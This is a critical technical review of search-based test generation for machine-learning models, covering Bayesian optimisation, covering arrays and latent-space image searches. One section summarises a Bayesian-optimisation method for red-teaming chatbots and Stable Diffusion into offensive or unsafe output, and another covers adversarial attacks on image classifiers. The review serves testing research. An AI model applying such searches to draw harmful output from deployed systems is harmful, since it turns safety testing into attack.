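An early trial of Gaussian processes in test generation made only limited use of them. In *Broadening the Search in Search-Based Software Testing*, Feldt and Poulding (2015) searched for test data of an exact length, such as an XML document of 1,000 characters. Their tool runs a program that writes data by making random choices, and the search adjusts the probabilities of those choices. The six problems had between 8 and 492 adjustable numbers, and each had two target lengths. Each algorithm had ten runs per target, 120 in all, with 2,000 evaluations per run. Each evaluation generated 200 pieces of data and measured how far their lengths were from the target.

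The hit rate was the share of a sample of 1,000 data, drawn after the search, that had exactly the wanted length. It was 0.2 per cent without search and 1.8 per cent for random search. The three evolutionary methods (differential evolution and two evolution strategies with a local search at the end) reached 3.5, 4.0 and 5.5 per cent. The highest hit rate, 8.5 per cent, came from a refined form of random search followed by a local search. The study did not test a genetic algorithm, although 23 of the 39 recent papers that Feldt and Poulding surveyed used one in some form.

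Feldt and Poulding tried the Gaussian process on only one problem, with 360 adjustable numbers, and they report its average error but no hit rate. The search started from 25 points, used the Gaussian process to predict the scores of many random candidates, evaluated the five with the best predictions and repeated these steps. The error was about 80 per cent of the target length after 2,000 pieces of data and often about 50 per cent after 20,000. The best evolutionary method reached about 39 per cent, but only after 400,000 pieces, so the Gaussian process got fairly close with a twentieth of the data. It is unclear how much its predictions helped, because there is no random search with the same 20,000 pieces to compare it with. The runs must have used fewer than 200 pieces per evaluation, since the 25 starting points would otherwise have needed 5,000, more than the 2,000 after which an error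 is already reported.

Reformulating the problem helped far more than any choice of optimiser. At each random choice, the tool tried every option, completed the document at random for each one, and kept the option whose document came closest to the target. About 97 per cent of the documents then had exactly 1,000 characters, without any earlier tuning of the probabilities.

### Failing test cases for text and image generators

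*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares its search with random choice for the same number of queries. The target was a described behaviour, namely any output that an automatic classifier marks as offensive or, for an image generator, unsafe. The search used the classifier's score, from −1 to 1, as its objective, and a score above 0 counted as a failure of the model.

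The simplest version of the method only picks inputs from a large ready-made pool. A separate language model turns each text into a vector, and the Gaussian process predicts the classifier's score from that vector. After 50 random queries, the search chooses inputs in batches of ten by expected improvement. It subtracts a penalty for texts that resemble failing cases it has already found, so that it doesn't return many versions of the same one.

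The table gives the approximate number of failing cases, calculated from the published hit rates shown in brackets. Two of the pools contain questions written by the language models Bloom and OPT-66B, and three contain dialogue. Marv and Friend chat are chatbots based on GPT-3.5.

| Model | Input pool | Queries | Random choice | Bayesian search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-3B | Bloom questions | 20,000 | 160 (0.8%) | 2,060 (10.3%) |
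| BlenderBot-3B | OPT-66B questions | 20,000 | 840 (4.2%) | 2,280 (11.4%) |
| BlenderBot-3B | ConvAI2 | 20,000 | 220 (1.1%) | 860 (4.3%) |
| BlenderBot-3B | Empathetic Dialogues | 20,000 | 560 (2.8%) | 1,400 (7.0%) |
| BlenderBot-3B | Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 20,000 | 5,040 (25.2%) | 10,040 (50.2%) |
| Marv | Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 5,000 | 1,775 (35.5%) | 3,815 (76.3%) |
| Friend chat | Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 5,000 | 535 (10.7%) | 2,020 (40.4%) |
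| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | OPT-66B image prompts | 5,000 | 277 (5.5%) | 1,380 (27.6%) |

With 10,000 queries, the search raised the hit rate on GPT-3 from 34.1 to 50.6 per cent for toxic output and from 24.1 to 40.4 per cent for profanity. Lee and colleagues looked up the outputs for both tests in an existing dataset instead of running the model again.

The gain over random choice ranges from about 1.5 times to 13 times, partly because the pools differ in size. Empathetic Dialogues has about 63,000 texts. If 2.8 per cent of them make BlenderBot fail, the pool contains only about 1,760 failing cases, so no method that picks from it could exceed a hit rate of about 9 per cent with 20,000 queries. The search found roughly four fifths of these cases. The Bloom pool has a million texts and perhaps 8,000 failing cases, so the search could beat random choice by a much larger factor.

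These numbers also depend on the automatic classifier, because a search that maximises its score may find texts that it scores highly by mistake. Lee and colleagues checked this for another version of their method, which also replaces words in the inputs. The classifier marked 224 of 500 sampled cases as failures, and a majority of three human judges agreed on 131 of them. The judges also found 55 failures that the classifier had missed, for a total of 186, so the automatic count was about a fifth too high in that sample. Lee and colleagues didn't run this check for random choice or for the version in the table.

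### Misclassified images and the number of dimensions

When the candidates are a fixed pool of texts, the computer can calculate the acquisition score of every one. When every pixel of an image can vary, there is no such list. Ru, Cobb and colleagues (2020), in *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack*, give two reasons why this makes optimisation harder. No practical number of queries can cover the space densely enough to learn the objective function, and finding the highest acquisition score becomes a hard search problem itself. A grid with ten values per dimension has 100 points in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty. The rule of thumb at the time was to use Bayesian optimisation for no more than about 20 dimensions.

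The kernel also shows why having many dimensions is a problem. If every input runs from 0 to 1, the squared distance between two random points averages D/6, where D is the number of dimensions. With two dimensions and a length scale of 0.5, the kernel value at that distance is 0.51, so knowing the result at one point helps a good deal in predicting the result at the other. With 100 dimensions and the same length scale, the kernel value is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. The Gaussian process then predicts the overall average, with full uncertainty, almost everywhere, so the acquisition scores do not guide the search.

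An ImageNet picture of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 dimensions, and *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* (2020) calls a direct Bayesian search over them practically infeasible. The usual remedy is to search for a small image and enlarge it. To find a slight change to a photograph that would make the classifier give a chosen wrong class, Ru and colleagues searched over changes of 48 × 48 pixels in three colours, or 6,912 numbers. They enlarged each change to full size by bilinear resizing, in which each new pixel is a weighted average of the nearest old ones, and added it to the photograph. This cuts the number of dimensions by a factor of 39, but the search can then find only smooth changes and will miss any wrong answer that requires a fine pattern of single pixels.

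They tested 50 correctly classified images from each of three datasets. For MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, they made one attempt per image towards each of the nine other classes, giving 450 attempts per dataset, with at most 1,000 queries per attempt. For ImageNet, they made one attempt per image towards a random class, with at most 2,000 queries. The acquisition function was a confidence bound. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. GenAttack is a genetic algorithm, while AutoZOOM and ZOO estimate the gradient from many queries.

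| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, sum of parts | 97 | 87 | 60 |
| Gaussian process, automatic image size | 98 | 87 | 32 |
| Gaussian process, standard | 82 | 72 | 16 |
| GenAttack | 92 | 68 | 12 |
| AutoZOOM | 99 | 38 | 2 |
| ZOO | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The standard Gaussian process was only slightly better than the genetic algorithm on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and worse on MNIST. Most of the gain came from two versions that handled dimensions differently. One chose the size of the small image from the results so far, because the best size differed between photographs. The other assumed that the objective is a sum of separate functions, each depending on only some of the numbers. On ImageNet it split the 6,912 numbers into 27 groups of 256, which are easier to model than all of them together.

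The method's advantage is that it needs fewer queries, and a genetic algorithm can match its success rate if allowed more. GenAttack reached the same 60 per cent on ImageNet after 4,711 queries, and the same 87 per cent on CIFAR-10 after 5,141. Ru and colleagues also warn that their method needs more computation than most alternatives, so it is worth using only when queries to the model are expensive. Their tables have no random baseline. To keep an image in its original class, Ru and colleagues rely on limiting the change to each pixel rather than on human judges.

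A tester who has a similar model to use as a substitute can save more queries. In *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024), the Gaussian process starts from the substitute's loss instead of a constant value. The search gives the substitute less weight if its predictions are poor.

### A simpler answer to high dimensions

Research since 2024 has shown that much of the difficulty in high dimensions came from how people set up the Gaussian process. The most effective correction is to increase the length scales in proportion to √D. In the example above, going from 2 to 100 dimensions would raise the length scale from 0.5 to about 3.5, and the typical kernel value would stay at 0.51. The model then assumes a smoother objective, which it can learn from fewer results. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization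 in High Dimensions* (2026) examines whether all inputs should share one length scale when there are few results to estimate it from.

A second correction is to maximise the logarithm of expected improvement. *Scalable neural network-based blackbox optimization* (2025) notes that in high dimensions expected improvement is often so close to zero that the computer rounds it to exactly zero over large regions. The search for its maximum then ends up on a plateau. The logarithm avoids this because it stays within the range a computer can represent. For example, 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ is too small for a computer's usual arithmetic, but its natural logarithm is about −921, so candidates can still be compared.

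Bayesian optimisation can work even with a linear model. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, replaced the flexible Gaussian process with linear regression, although standard references advise against this. Plain linear regression performed very badly on most problems because its predictions and uncertainty both grow towards the edges of the search space, so the next query always falls on the boundary. They removed this bias by mapping the inputs onto a sphere, where all points are equally far from the centre. The linear model then matched the best methods on problems with 60 to more than 6,000 dimensions. They tentatively suggest that, with about as many queries as dimensions, there may be too little data to learn anything more complicated than a linear trend.

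*BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading methods and random search on six problems with 60 to 6,392 dimensions. Most methods ran for 1,000 rounds, and each was repeated with 20 random seeds. An ordinary Gaussian process with scaled length scales and logarithmic expected improvement was competitive with the more complex methods. Adding a *trust region*, which restricts the search to the surroundings of the best input so far, didn't improve it. Fitting only the last 100 results made about 20,000 queries practical, and this version was competitive with a much more complicated method. *BO-Arena* also found that several recent papers had claimed progress by comparing their methods with weak or faulty versions of the ordinary Gaussian process method. The best method still depends on the problem, as a different one came first on each of three artificial test functions.

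These problems include car design and the control of simulated robots, and success on them means a better score rather than a hit on a chosen output. A full-size ImageNet picture also has about 42 times as many dimensions as the largest of them. The results still bear on the 2020 image experiment, because its standard Gaussian process predates the scaled length scales. Part of the experiment's low hit rate on ImageNet may therefore come from a poor configuration, not only from the number of dimensions.

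## Covering combinations of outputs in an income classifier

The searches described so far look for one output at a time. A tester may instead want a set of inputs that produces many kinds of output, including unusual combinations. Rihani proposes reverse n-wise output testing for this purpose. The tester lists properties of the output and divides each into a few bands, such as low, medium and high confidence. An algorithm then lists combinations so that every pair of bands from two different properties occurs at least once. Finally, a search looks for an input to produce each combination.

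### Covering arrays

The list is a *covering array*, a table with one row per test and one column per factor. In an array of strength 2, every pair of values from any two columns appears in at least one row. Testers normally use these arrays for inputs. *Combinatorial Testing* (Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an online shop with four settings (log-in type, membership, discount and shipping), each with three options. There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, but nine tests can cover every pair of options, because each test covers six pairs. The saving grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 combinations, and *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows an array that covers all their pairs in six tests.

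One common algorithm builds the array column by column. For two factors with two values each, it starts with all four combinations. To add a third factor with three values, it first gives each existing row the value that covers the most new pairs. This covers 8 of the 12, and the algorithm then adds two rows to cover the other four.

Testers often cover pairs of settings because many software failures depend on only one or two. In the studies that Bryce and colleagues collect, tests of all pairs would trigger between 62 per cent of failures (in network security software) and 97 per cent (in medical devices), and no failure needed more than six settings. These figures describe the inputs of ordinary programs, so they are not evidence for the assumption behind Rihani's method that a learned model's failures depend on pairs of output properties.

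Rihani tried the method on a model with 162 possible combinations of five output properties. Since 162 = 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2, four of the properties must have three bands and one must have two. There are six ways to choose two three-band properties, each giving nine pairs of bands, and four ways to combine a three-band property with the two-band one, each giving six pairs. The ten rows below cover all 54 + 24 = 78 pairs. The first nine rows are the shop's nine tests with an extra column. A dash means any band will do.

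| Row | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 | Property 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | B |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | A |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | B |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | – | – | A |

Each row of output values is a target, so the tester has to find an input that produces it, whereas a row of input values can be set directly and run as a test.

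### The search for each row

Written as a formula, Rihani's count of wrong bands, with its penalty for infeasible inputs, is:

J(x) = Σ [bᵢ(f(x)) ≠ tᵢ] + penalty(x)

Here bᵢ(f(x)) is the band of the i-th property for input x, tᵢ is the target band given in the row, and the bracket equals 1 if the two bands differ and 0 if they match. A feasible input that hits its target scores 0.

Rihani describes two ways to minimise it, a genetic algorithm with a population of 200 and Bayesian optimisation, which uses expected improvement to choose each new query. Neither needs gradients, which suits the XGBoost model in the experiment. XGBoost adds up the results of many decision trees, so its output is constant over small regions of the input and jumps between them.

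The stated budget is 150 queries per target. The genetic algorithm can't have kept to it, because scoring its first population already takes 200.

### The census experiment

The experiment used the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records with columns such as age, education, occupation and marital status. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Rihani injected eight faults to see how many each set of tests would reveal.

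The 189 tests found by search covered 96.8 per cent of the pairs and revealed all eight faults. The paper's conclusion compares this coverage with 62.3 per cent for an ordinary covering array over the inputs and 74.1 per cent for DeepCT. DeepCT was designed to cover combinations of neuron activations, and XGBoost has no neurons, so the comparison with DeepCT is hard to interpret.

Random sampling is a better baseline, and it did better than the other two baselines. With 189 tests, it covered 89.2 per cent of the pairs and revealed six of the eight faults. The search covered 7.6 percentage points more, or about six of the 78 pairs, and revealed two more faults. The difference of two faults could easily be chance. The faults may also have favoured the method, because they involved calibration, fairness and decision boundaries, the same kinds of property that it sets out to cover.

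Even this comparison favours the search, because it made roughly 150 times as many queries. The extra queries matter most for rare pairs. A pair that appears in one random row out of 1,000 has an 83 per cent chance of being absent from 189 random rows, but it is almost certain to appear among 28,350 (189 × 150). XGBoost is fast enough for a random run of that size, since the whole search reportedly took 1.8 minutes, but Rihani doesn't report one.

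### Figures that do not add up

The suite has 189 tests, more than the 162 combinations it is meant to sample, so at least 27 tests must repeat a combination. Testing each combination once would take fewer tests and cover all interactions, not just pairs. The paper describes the suite as 0.0007 per cent of exhaustive testing, which would take 26 million tests, but for pairs of output bands the relevant comparison is with the ten rows above.

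Rihani also reports how many combinations each suite covers per test, but these figures can't be right. Five properties form ten pairs, so every test covers exactly ten combinations. If the count includes each distinct combination only once, 189 tests can't average more than 78 / 189, or about 0.4.

The coverage figure of 96.8 per cent also doesn't match a whole number of the 78 pairs, since 75 pairs would be 96.2 per cent and 76 would be 97.4. Excluding impossible pairs doesn't explain the mismatch, because no total of 78 or fewer gives both 96.8 and 89.2 per cent. The figures could be averages over several runs.

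The most important missing number is the hit rate for the 189 rows. In a suite this large, coverage can be high even when the hit rate is low. Ten successful rows, about 5 per cent of the suite, could cover every pair if they were the right ten. An input that misses its target also still covers the ten pairs in the combination it produces instead.

Coverage can be lower than the share of rows that succeed, contrary to Rihani's guarantee. Suppose only two pairs of bands are possible, and an array of four rows contains one pair three times and the other once. If the search succeeds on the three identical rows and fails on the fourth, 75 per cent of the rows succeed but coverage is only 50 per cent. The array is legitimate because a covering array must contain each pair at least once and may repeat it.

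A weaker guarantee holds if the array covers all 78 pairs. Each failed row removes at most ten of them, so if F rows fail, coverage is at least 1 − 10F/78. One failure lowers the guaranteed coverage to 87 per cent, and eight failures leave no guarantee.

### Combinations that no input can produce

Some rows may be impossible to satisfy. Rihani's lowest confidence band is for probabilities under 0.4. If confidence means the probability of the predicted class, no input can reach this band, because the more likely of two classes always has a probability of at least 0.5. The band appears in 11 of the 78 pairs (three with each of the other three-band properties and two with the two-band property), so in that case coverage could not exceed 67 / 78, or 85.9 per cent. Both the search and random sampling reportedly achieved higher coverage than this.

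Confidence may instead mean the probability of earning more than $50,000. Every band is then reachable, but two pairs are impossible if the model predicts high income when this probability passes one half: a probability under 0.4 with a prediction of high income, and a high probability with a prediction of low income. The maximum coverage is then 76 / 78, or 97.4 per cent, so the result of 96.8 per cent could be either impossible or close to the maximum, depending on how confidence is defined.

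Impossible combinations also occur in input testing, where testers can usually list them beforehand. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example where constraints leave 34 of 36 combinations valid. Serra and colleagues note that, for on-off switches, forbidding some pairs changes finding the smallest array from an easy problem to an NP-hard one, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Forbidding some pairs can also rule out others. If switch 1 can't be on while switch 2 is off, and switch 2 can't be on while switch 3 is off, then switch 1 can't be on while switch 3 is off.

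Rihani proposes passing such constraints to a logic solver when building the array. This works for rules the tester knows, such as the two about probability and predicted class. Other combinations may be impossible only because of what the model learned from its data, and the tester has no list of those. When a search fails, the tester doesn't know whether to remove the row or let the search run longer.

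### Properties that need more than one prediction

The method requires each test to fall into one band of each property. This is straightforward for confidence, but calibration and fairness are harder to assign to a single test because, according to Rihani's introduction, both are defined over collections of predictions.

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the people it gives an 80 per cent chance of a high income, about 80 per cent should have one. A single person either has a high income or doesn't, so one prediction of 80 per cent can't be well or badly calibrated. A row invented by a search doesn't even have a true income to compare with the prediction, because it describes no real person.

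Fairness has at least two meanings. *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Saha, Aggarwal and Hans, 2021) describes both for tables like Adult. *Group fairness* compares how often two groups receive the favourable outcome. Under a common rule in the United States, the rate in the disadvantaged group should be at least 0.8 times the rate in the other. *Individual fairness* means that the model treats two rows alike if they differ only in a protected attribute such as sex.

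A search can look for individual unfairness if each test queries the model once for each of two rows. Saha and colleagues ran such pairs on a decision tree trained on the Adult dataset, and the prediction changed for 14.3 per cent of the held-out rows.

Group fairness and calibration measurements depend on which rows are in the test set, and a search chooses rows because they are unusual. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) note in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* that a measure such as accuracy is an average over test cases, so it describes the system in use only if the cases are complete, numerous and representative. For a random forest trained on Adult, Saha and colleagues measured a fairness ratio of 0.29 on held-out rows and 0.68 on synthetic rows meant to resemble the training data. Both ratios are below 0.8, but the second is more than twice the first.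 A suite with an equal number of rows for each unusual combination would resemble the population even less. It can show that a combination of outputs exists, but a calibration error or fairness ratio calculated from it is not a reliable estimate for the people the model will assess.

### Realistic rows in a table

Table rows can also be invalid. A randomly generated census row may describe a married child or a retired person with a new full-time job and no income. Rihani's penalty for infeasible inputs can exclude combinations that the tester has thought of, but the columns of real data also have many weaker relationships.

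Saha and colleagues' tool, AITEST, learns such relationships from the training data. It records the distribution of each column and how some columns depend on others, such as the range of salaries at each level of education, then generates the columns in an order that follows these dependencies. In 1,000 synthetic rows for a version of the Adult dataset, it produced no value outside the range found in the data for similar people. Two neural generators, CTGAN and TVAE, produced 26 and 49 rows with out-of-range values.

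AITEST also reaches chosen parts of the model's behaviour without a search. It trains a single decision tree to imitate the model. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions on the input that ends in a predicted class, and the tool covers a path by generating rows that meet its conditions. For a random forest trained on Adult, this tree had 4,171 paths. The held-out rows followed 1,829 of them, and the same number of synthetic rows followed all 4,171. Full coverage is expected, because the tool generates rows for each path in turn, but the extra paths also revealed more failures, roughly in proportion to their number. Tests of individual fairness failed on 702 of the 1,829 paths (38 per cent) and on 1,809 of the 4,171 (43 per cent).

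The method depends on how well the tree imitates the model. On the same dataset, agreement on held-out rows ranged from 89 per cent for a nearest-neighbour model to 100 per cent for a random forest. Even a tree that always predicted the same class as the model wouldn't let the tester target a chosen probability, so AITEST covers decision regions and not the probability bands that Rihani wants.

Fairness tests that alter only one column can also create unrealistic rows. In Adult, changing the sex of a man whose family role is "husband" gives a female husband, and the model's prediction for that row may reflect the contradiction more than any bias. *TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) first measures how much information the protected attribute gives about each of the other columns. If the link is weak, it changes only the attribute. Otherwise, it uses a neural network that encodes the row without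 the attribute and rebuilds it with the new value, so that related columns change as well.

On Adult, they changed race alone, and all 6,032 test rows still satisfied rules mined from the dataset. They used the network to change sex, and 99.8 per cent of the rows satisfied the rules. On a small German credit dataset, sex had only weak links to any single column, so the tool changed it alone, but just 45 per cent of the altered rows satisfied the rules. Weak links between pairs of columns therefore don't guarantee a realistic row. The rules are only patterns that an algorithm found in the data, and the study had no human judges.

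### Other measures of output coverage

Researchers were measuring tests by their outputs before Rihani's paper. In *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*, Mani and colleagues (2019) counted how many tests fall in each class and how many lie near a decision boundary, and checked whether the tests are spread evenly across the boundaries between all pairs of classes. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) treats the class as one more factor beside the input features when it counts covered combinations. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes two tools, ATOM (2023) and LV-CIT (2024), for classifiers that can give an image several labels at once. Both treat combinations of labels as test targets, which is close to Rihani's idea. Rihani adds an attempt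 to cover several different properties of a prediction together.

Later work in 2026 mostly still builds combinations from inputs. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), for example, combines altered images with altered questions to test models that answer questions about pictures. It judges a set of tests by the failures they expose, not by input coverage alone, because earlier research had found that tests with higher neuron coverage don't always find more defects.

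Two studies of applications built on language models measured output coverage as the share of known clusters of failures that a method reaches. *STELLAR* (2026) compared an evolutionary search with random sampling and with combinatorial tests of the inputs. The search found substantially more failures, but on the weaker models the two simpler methods sometimes covered as many clusters. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) changed the search to favour variety. This raised its average coverage to 78 per cent, the same as for random sampling, and it still found many more failures. Random sampling thus compares well with guided search at covering many kinds of output, as it did on the census data, even where the guided search clearly finds more failures.

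## Searching inside an image generator, with people as judges

AITEST kept its synthetic census rows plausible by learning how the columns of real data depend on each other. Neighbouring pixels also depend on each other, but nobody can list the rules. A tester who wants realistic pictures can instead search the latent space of an image generator. Each candidate is a vector, which the generator turns into a picture for the classifier.

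Searching inside an image generator mostly prevents the noise images that pixel searches produce. It also makes it harder to preserve the label, because the search can redraw a whole digit. No program reliably detects a changed label, so the more careful studies use paid human judges to check the images.

### Three kinds of generator

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) has an encoder network that compresses a picture into a vector and a decoder network that rebuilds the picture from it. The encoder returns a mean and a variance for each number in the vector, and the decoder works from a random draw around the means. Training minimises the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture, plus a penalty when the vectors stray from a standard bell curve. The random draw forces nearby vectors to decode into similar pictures. The penalty keeps the vectors close together around zero, so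 a tester can later draw a new vector from the bell curve and expect a reasonable picture.

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random vectors into pictures, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these from real ones. GAN pictures are often more realistic than those of a VAE, but training is less stable, and the generator may learn only part of the variety in the data. A *conditional* GAN also takes a class label, so the tester can ask for a picture of a 5.

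A *diffusion model* is trained to reverse a process that adds noise to real pictures in many small steps. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. Stable Diffusion, a well-known example, does this on a compressed form of the picture, guided by a text prompt, then decodes the result to full size.

In all three cases the generator has learned to produce only images that resemble its training pictures. A random 28 × 28 grid of grey values is almost certain to look like static, because digits make up a tiny fraction of the possible grids. A random latent vector usually decodes into something like a digit, and few vectors, if any, decode into static. The vector's small size helps but isn't essential. The Stable Diffusion vectors in the benchmark described below have 16,384 numbers, about five times as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph has colour values,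 and the noise removal and the prompt keep those pictures plausible.

### Sinvad

In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) ran the same hill climb on pixels and on the latent vectors of a VAE. The target was a chosen level of *surprise adequacy*, which measures how unusual a classifier's internal activity is compared with its activity on the training data. The search added a random amount to one number at a time and kept the change if it moved the surprise closer to the target. Both versions reached similar scores, but the pixel search produced static, while the latent search produced an image that looked to the researchers like a digit.

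Their tool, Sinvad, can also search for a picture that the classifier puts in a chosen class t. It encodes a test image i₀, makes noisy copies of the vector and runs a genetic algorithm to minimise

f(i) = |E(i) − E(i₀)| if the classifier labels i as t, and infinity otherwise,

where E is the encoder. Among the pictures that reach the target class, the algorithm therefore prefers those closest to the original.

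Kang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that this search "quite often fails". *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, the longer version of the study by Kang, Feldt and Yoo, gives success rates for MNIST, based on 1,000 attempts for each pair of digits. The search succeeded 17 or 18 per cent of the time between 0 and 1, depending on the direction, and 94 or 98 per cent of the time between 4 and 9. The average over all 90 ordered pairs is about 67 per cent.

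The objective function probably accounts for some of the failures. Every candidate outside the target class scores infinity, so the scores give the search no direction until a candidate reaches the class by chance. The published algorithm also shrinks its mutations by 30 per cent after a round without progress. This is sensible when the search is closing in on the original picture, but it makes the target class harder to reach in the first place.

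A high hit rate for a pair of classes suggests that the network has trouble separating them, which may point to faulty training data. To test this, Kang and colleagues mixed up some of the training labels for three pairs of digits that the network normally kept apart. For mixtures of up to 10 per cent, the amount of mixing correlated more strongly with the rise in Sinvad's hit rate (0.88) than with the rise in the error rate on ordinary test images (0.53).

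Kang and colleagues also asked about 300 people for each of two datasets, handwritten digits and handwritten letters, to rate from 1 to 5 how much a picture resembled each of two classes. The pictures came from Sinvad, two pixel-based attacks and the original test sets. A picture's confusion score was 5 minus the difference between its two ratings, so one rated 3 for both "7" and "9" scored 5. Of the four versions of each starting image, the Sinvad version was the most confusing in 55 per cent of cases for digits and 58 per cent for letters. Static would also score 5 if people gave it the lowest rating for both classes, so they checked the sum of the two ratings as well. For digits, the sum averaged 6.12 for Sinvad and 6.24 for real images, a difference that could be due to chance.

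The latent search had thus changed what the pictures showed, while the pixel attacks had mostly changed only the classifier's answer. That makes the latent space a better model of how people see digits, but it can also make it less useful for finding errors, because the classifier isn't wrong to call a picture a 9 if people can't tell whether it is a 7 or a 9.

A weak generator can also cause classification errors before any search begins. Kang and colleagues tested a ten-class classifier that was right on 67.4 per cent of small ImageNet photographs. When the same photographs were encoded and rebuilt by a VAE, accuracy fell to 59.5 per cent with a very deep VAE and to 32.6 per cent with a simple one.

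### A genetic algorithm for any generator

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, put all three kinds of generator into one search program, so that differences between search methods would not affect the comparison. Their target is looser than a chosen class, since any wrong answer counts. The objective function, which they call fitness, is

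fitness(x) = p(expected class) − the highest p of any other class,

where p is the classifier's probability for picture x. If the expected class is "cat", a picture with 0.70 for cat and 0.20 for dog scores 0.50, and one with 0.55 and 0.40 scores 0.15. At 0.46 for cat and 0.49 for dog the score is −0.03, and the classifier's answer has changed. Unlike Sinvad's objective, this one shows which of two correctly classified pictures is nearer to an error.

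The program takes a *seed*, a latent vector for a picture of known class, and works as follows:

1. Make the seed's picture and run the classifier on it. Discard the seed if the answer is already wrong.
2. Make 25 altered copies of the seed vector z by the rule z + δε, where ε is a vector of random draws from a standard bell curve and δ is the step size.
3. Turn the 25 vectors into pictures, run the classifier and calculate each picture's fitness.
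4. If the lowest fitness is below zero, return that picture and stop.
5. If the lowest fitness is the same as in the previous round, double δ. Otherwise set it back to its starting value.
6. Keep the ten best vectors. Make 15 children, each with the first part of one parent and the rest of another, and mutate them with the current δ.
7. Move any number outside the range seen for that generator back to the limit, and return to step 3. Give up after 250 rounds.

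A seed can therefore use up to 6,250 queries. The doubling in step 5 lets the search jump away from a vector when no neighbour improves on it. Maryam and colleagues tried two starting values for δ, a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the range of the latent numbers. If the numbers run from −4 to 4, the larger step starts at 0.008 and reaches 0.064 after three rounds without progress. The smaller one starts at 0.0008 and would need ten such rounds to reach about a tenth of the range. Any improvement resets δ. This may be why the smaller step so often ran out of rounds on MNIST, where it changed the classifier's answer for only 4 of 99 VAE seeds, while the larger step succeeded on all 99.

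### From 100 seeds to a few real errors

The benchmark has five tasks: MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs, and two ImageNet classes (teddy bears and pizzas). Each of the three generators supplied 100 seeds per task. The VAE seeds were encoded test images, while the GAN and the diffusion model started from random vectors and a class label or prompt. The diffusion model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Maryam and colleagues trained further on each task.

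The researchers then recruited 364 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Two people judged each misclassified picture, choosing one of the task's classes or an answer such as "not a handwritten digit". Every survey included one picture with an obvious answer, and the researchers dropped anyone who got it wrong.

For each group of 100 seeds at the larger step size, the table gives four counts: the seeds whose picture the classifier initially got right, the seeds for which the search then found a misclassified picture, the pictures that both judges accepted as valid, and the valid pictures that still belonged to their original class.

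| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99 / 99 / 73 / 36 | 99 / 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers | 66 / 66 / 26 / 8 | 84 / 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 87 / 54 / 37 |
| Teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 87 / 82 / 46 |
| Pizza | 25 / 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 73 / 63 |

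For CIFAR-10 with a GAN, the classifier recognised the pictures from 69 of the 100 seeds. The search changed the classifier's answer for all 69, a hit rate of 100 per cent by the usual measure. Both judges accepted only 22 of the 69 pictures as valid, and only five of those still showed the original kind of object. The diffusion model began with 87 usable seeds and ended with 37 real errors. On pizzas, it began with 73 usable seeds and ended with 63 pictures that people still called pizza.

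Across the whole table, the search produced 1,104 misclassified pictures from 1,500 seeds. People accepted 687 of them as valid, and 363 of those had kept their label. About a third of the 1,104 apparent failures were therefore real errors by the classifier.

The GAN preserved the most labels on the two digit tasks, and the diffusion model preserved the most on the three photographic ones. Maryam and colleagues write that diffusion outperformed the GAN on CIFAR-10 by up to 32 times, but the figures are 37 and 5, so 32 is the difference and the ratio is about 7. The VAE's high percentages on ImageNet are based on very few images. Its seeds were real photographs, but the classifier recognised only 14 of 100 teddy bears after the VAE had reconstructed them.

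Diffusion also takes far longer. On CIFAR-10, the GAN search needed about 26 rounds per seed and the diffusion search about 14. With 25 pictures per round and the average generation times Maryam and colleagues list, this comes to roughly one second per seed for the GAN and 11 minutes for the diffusion model.

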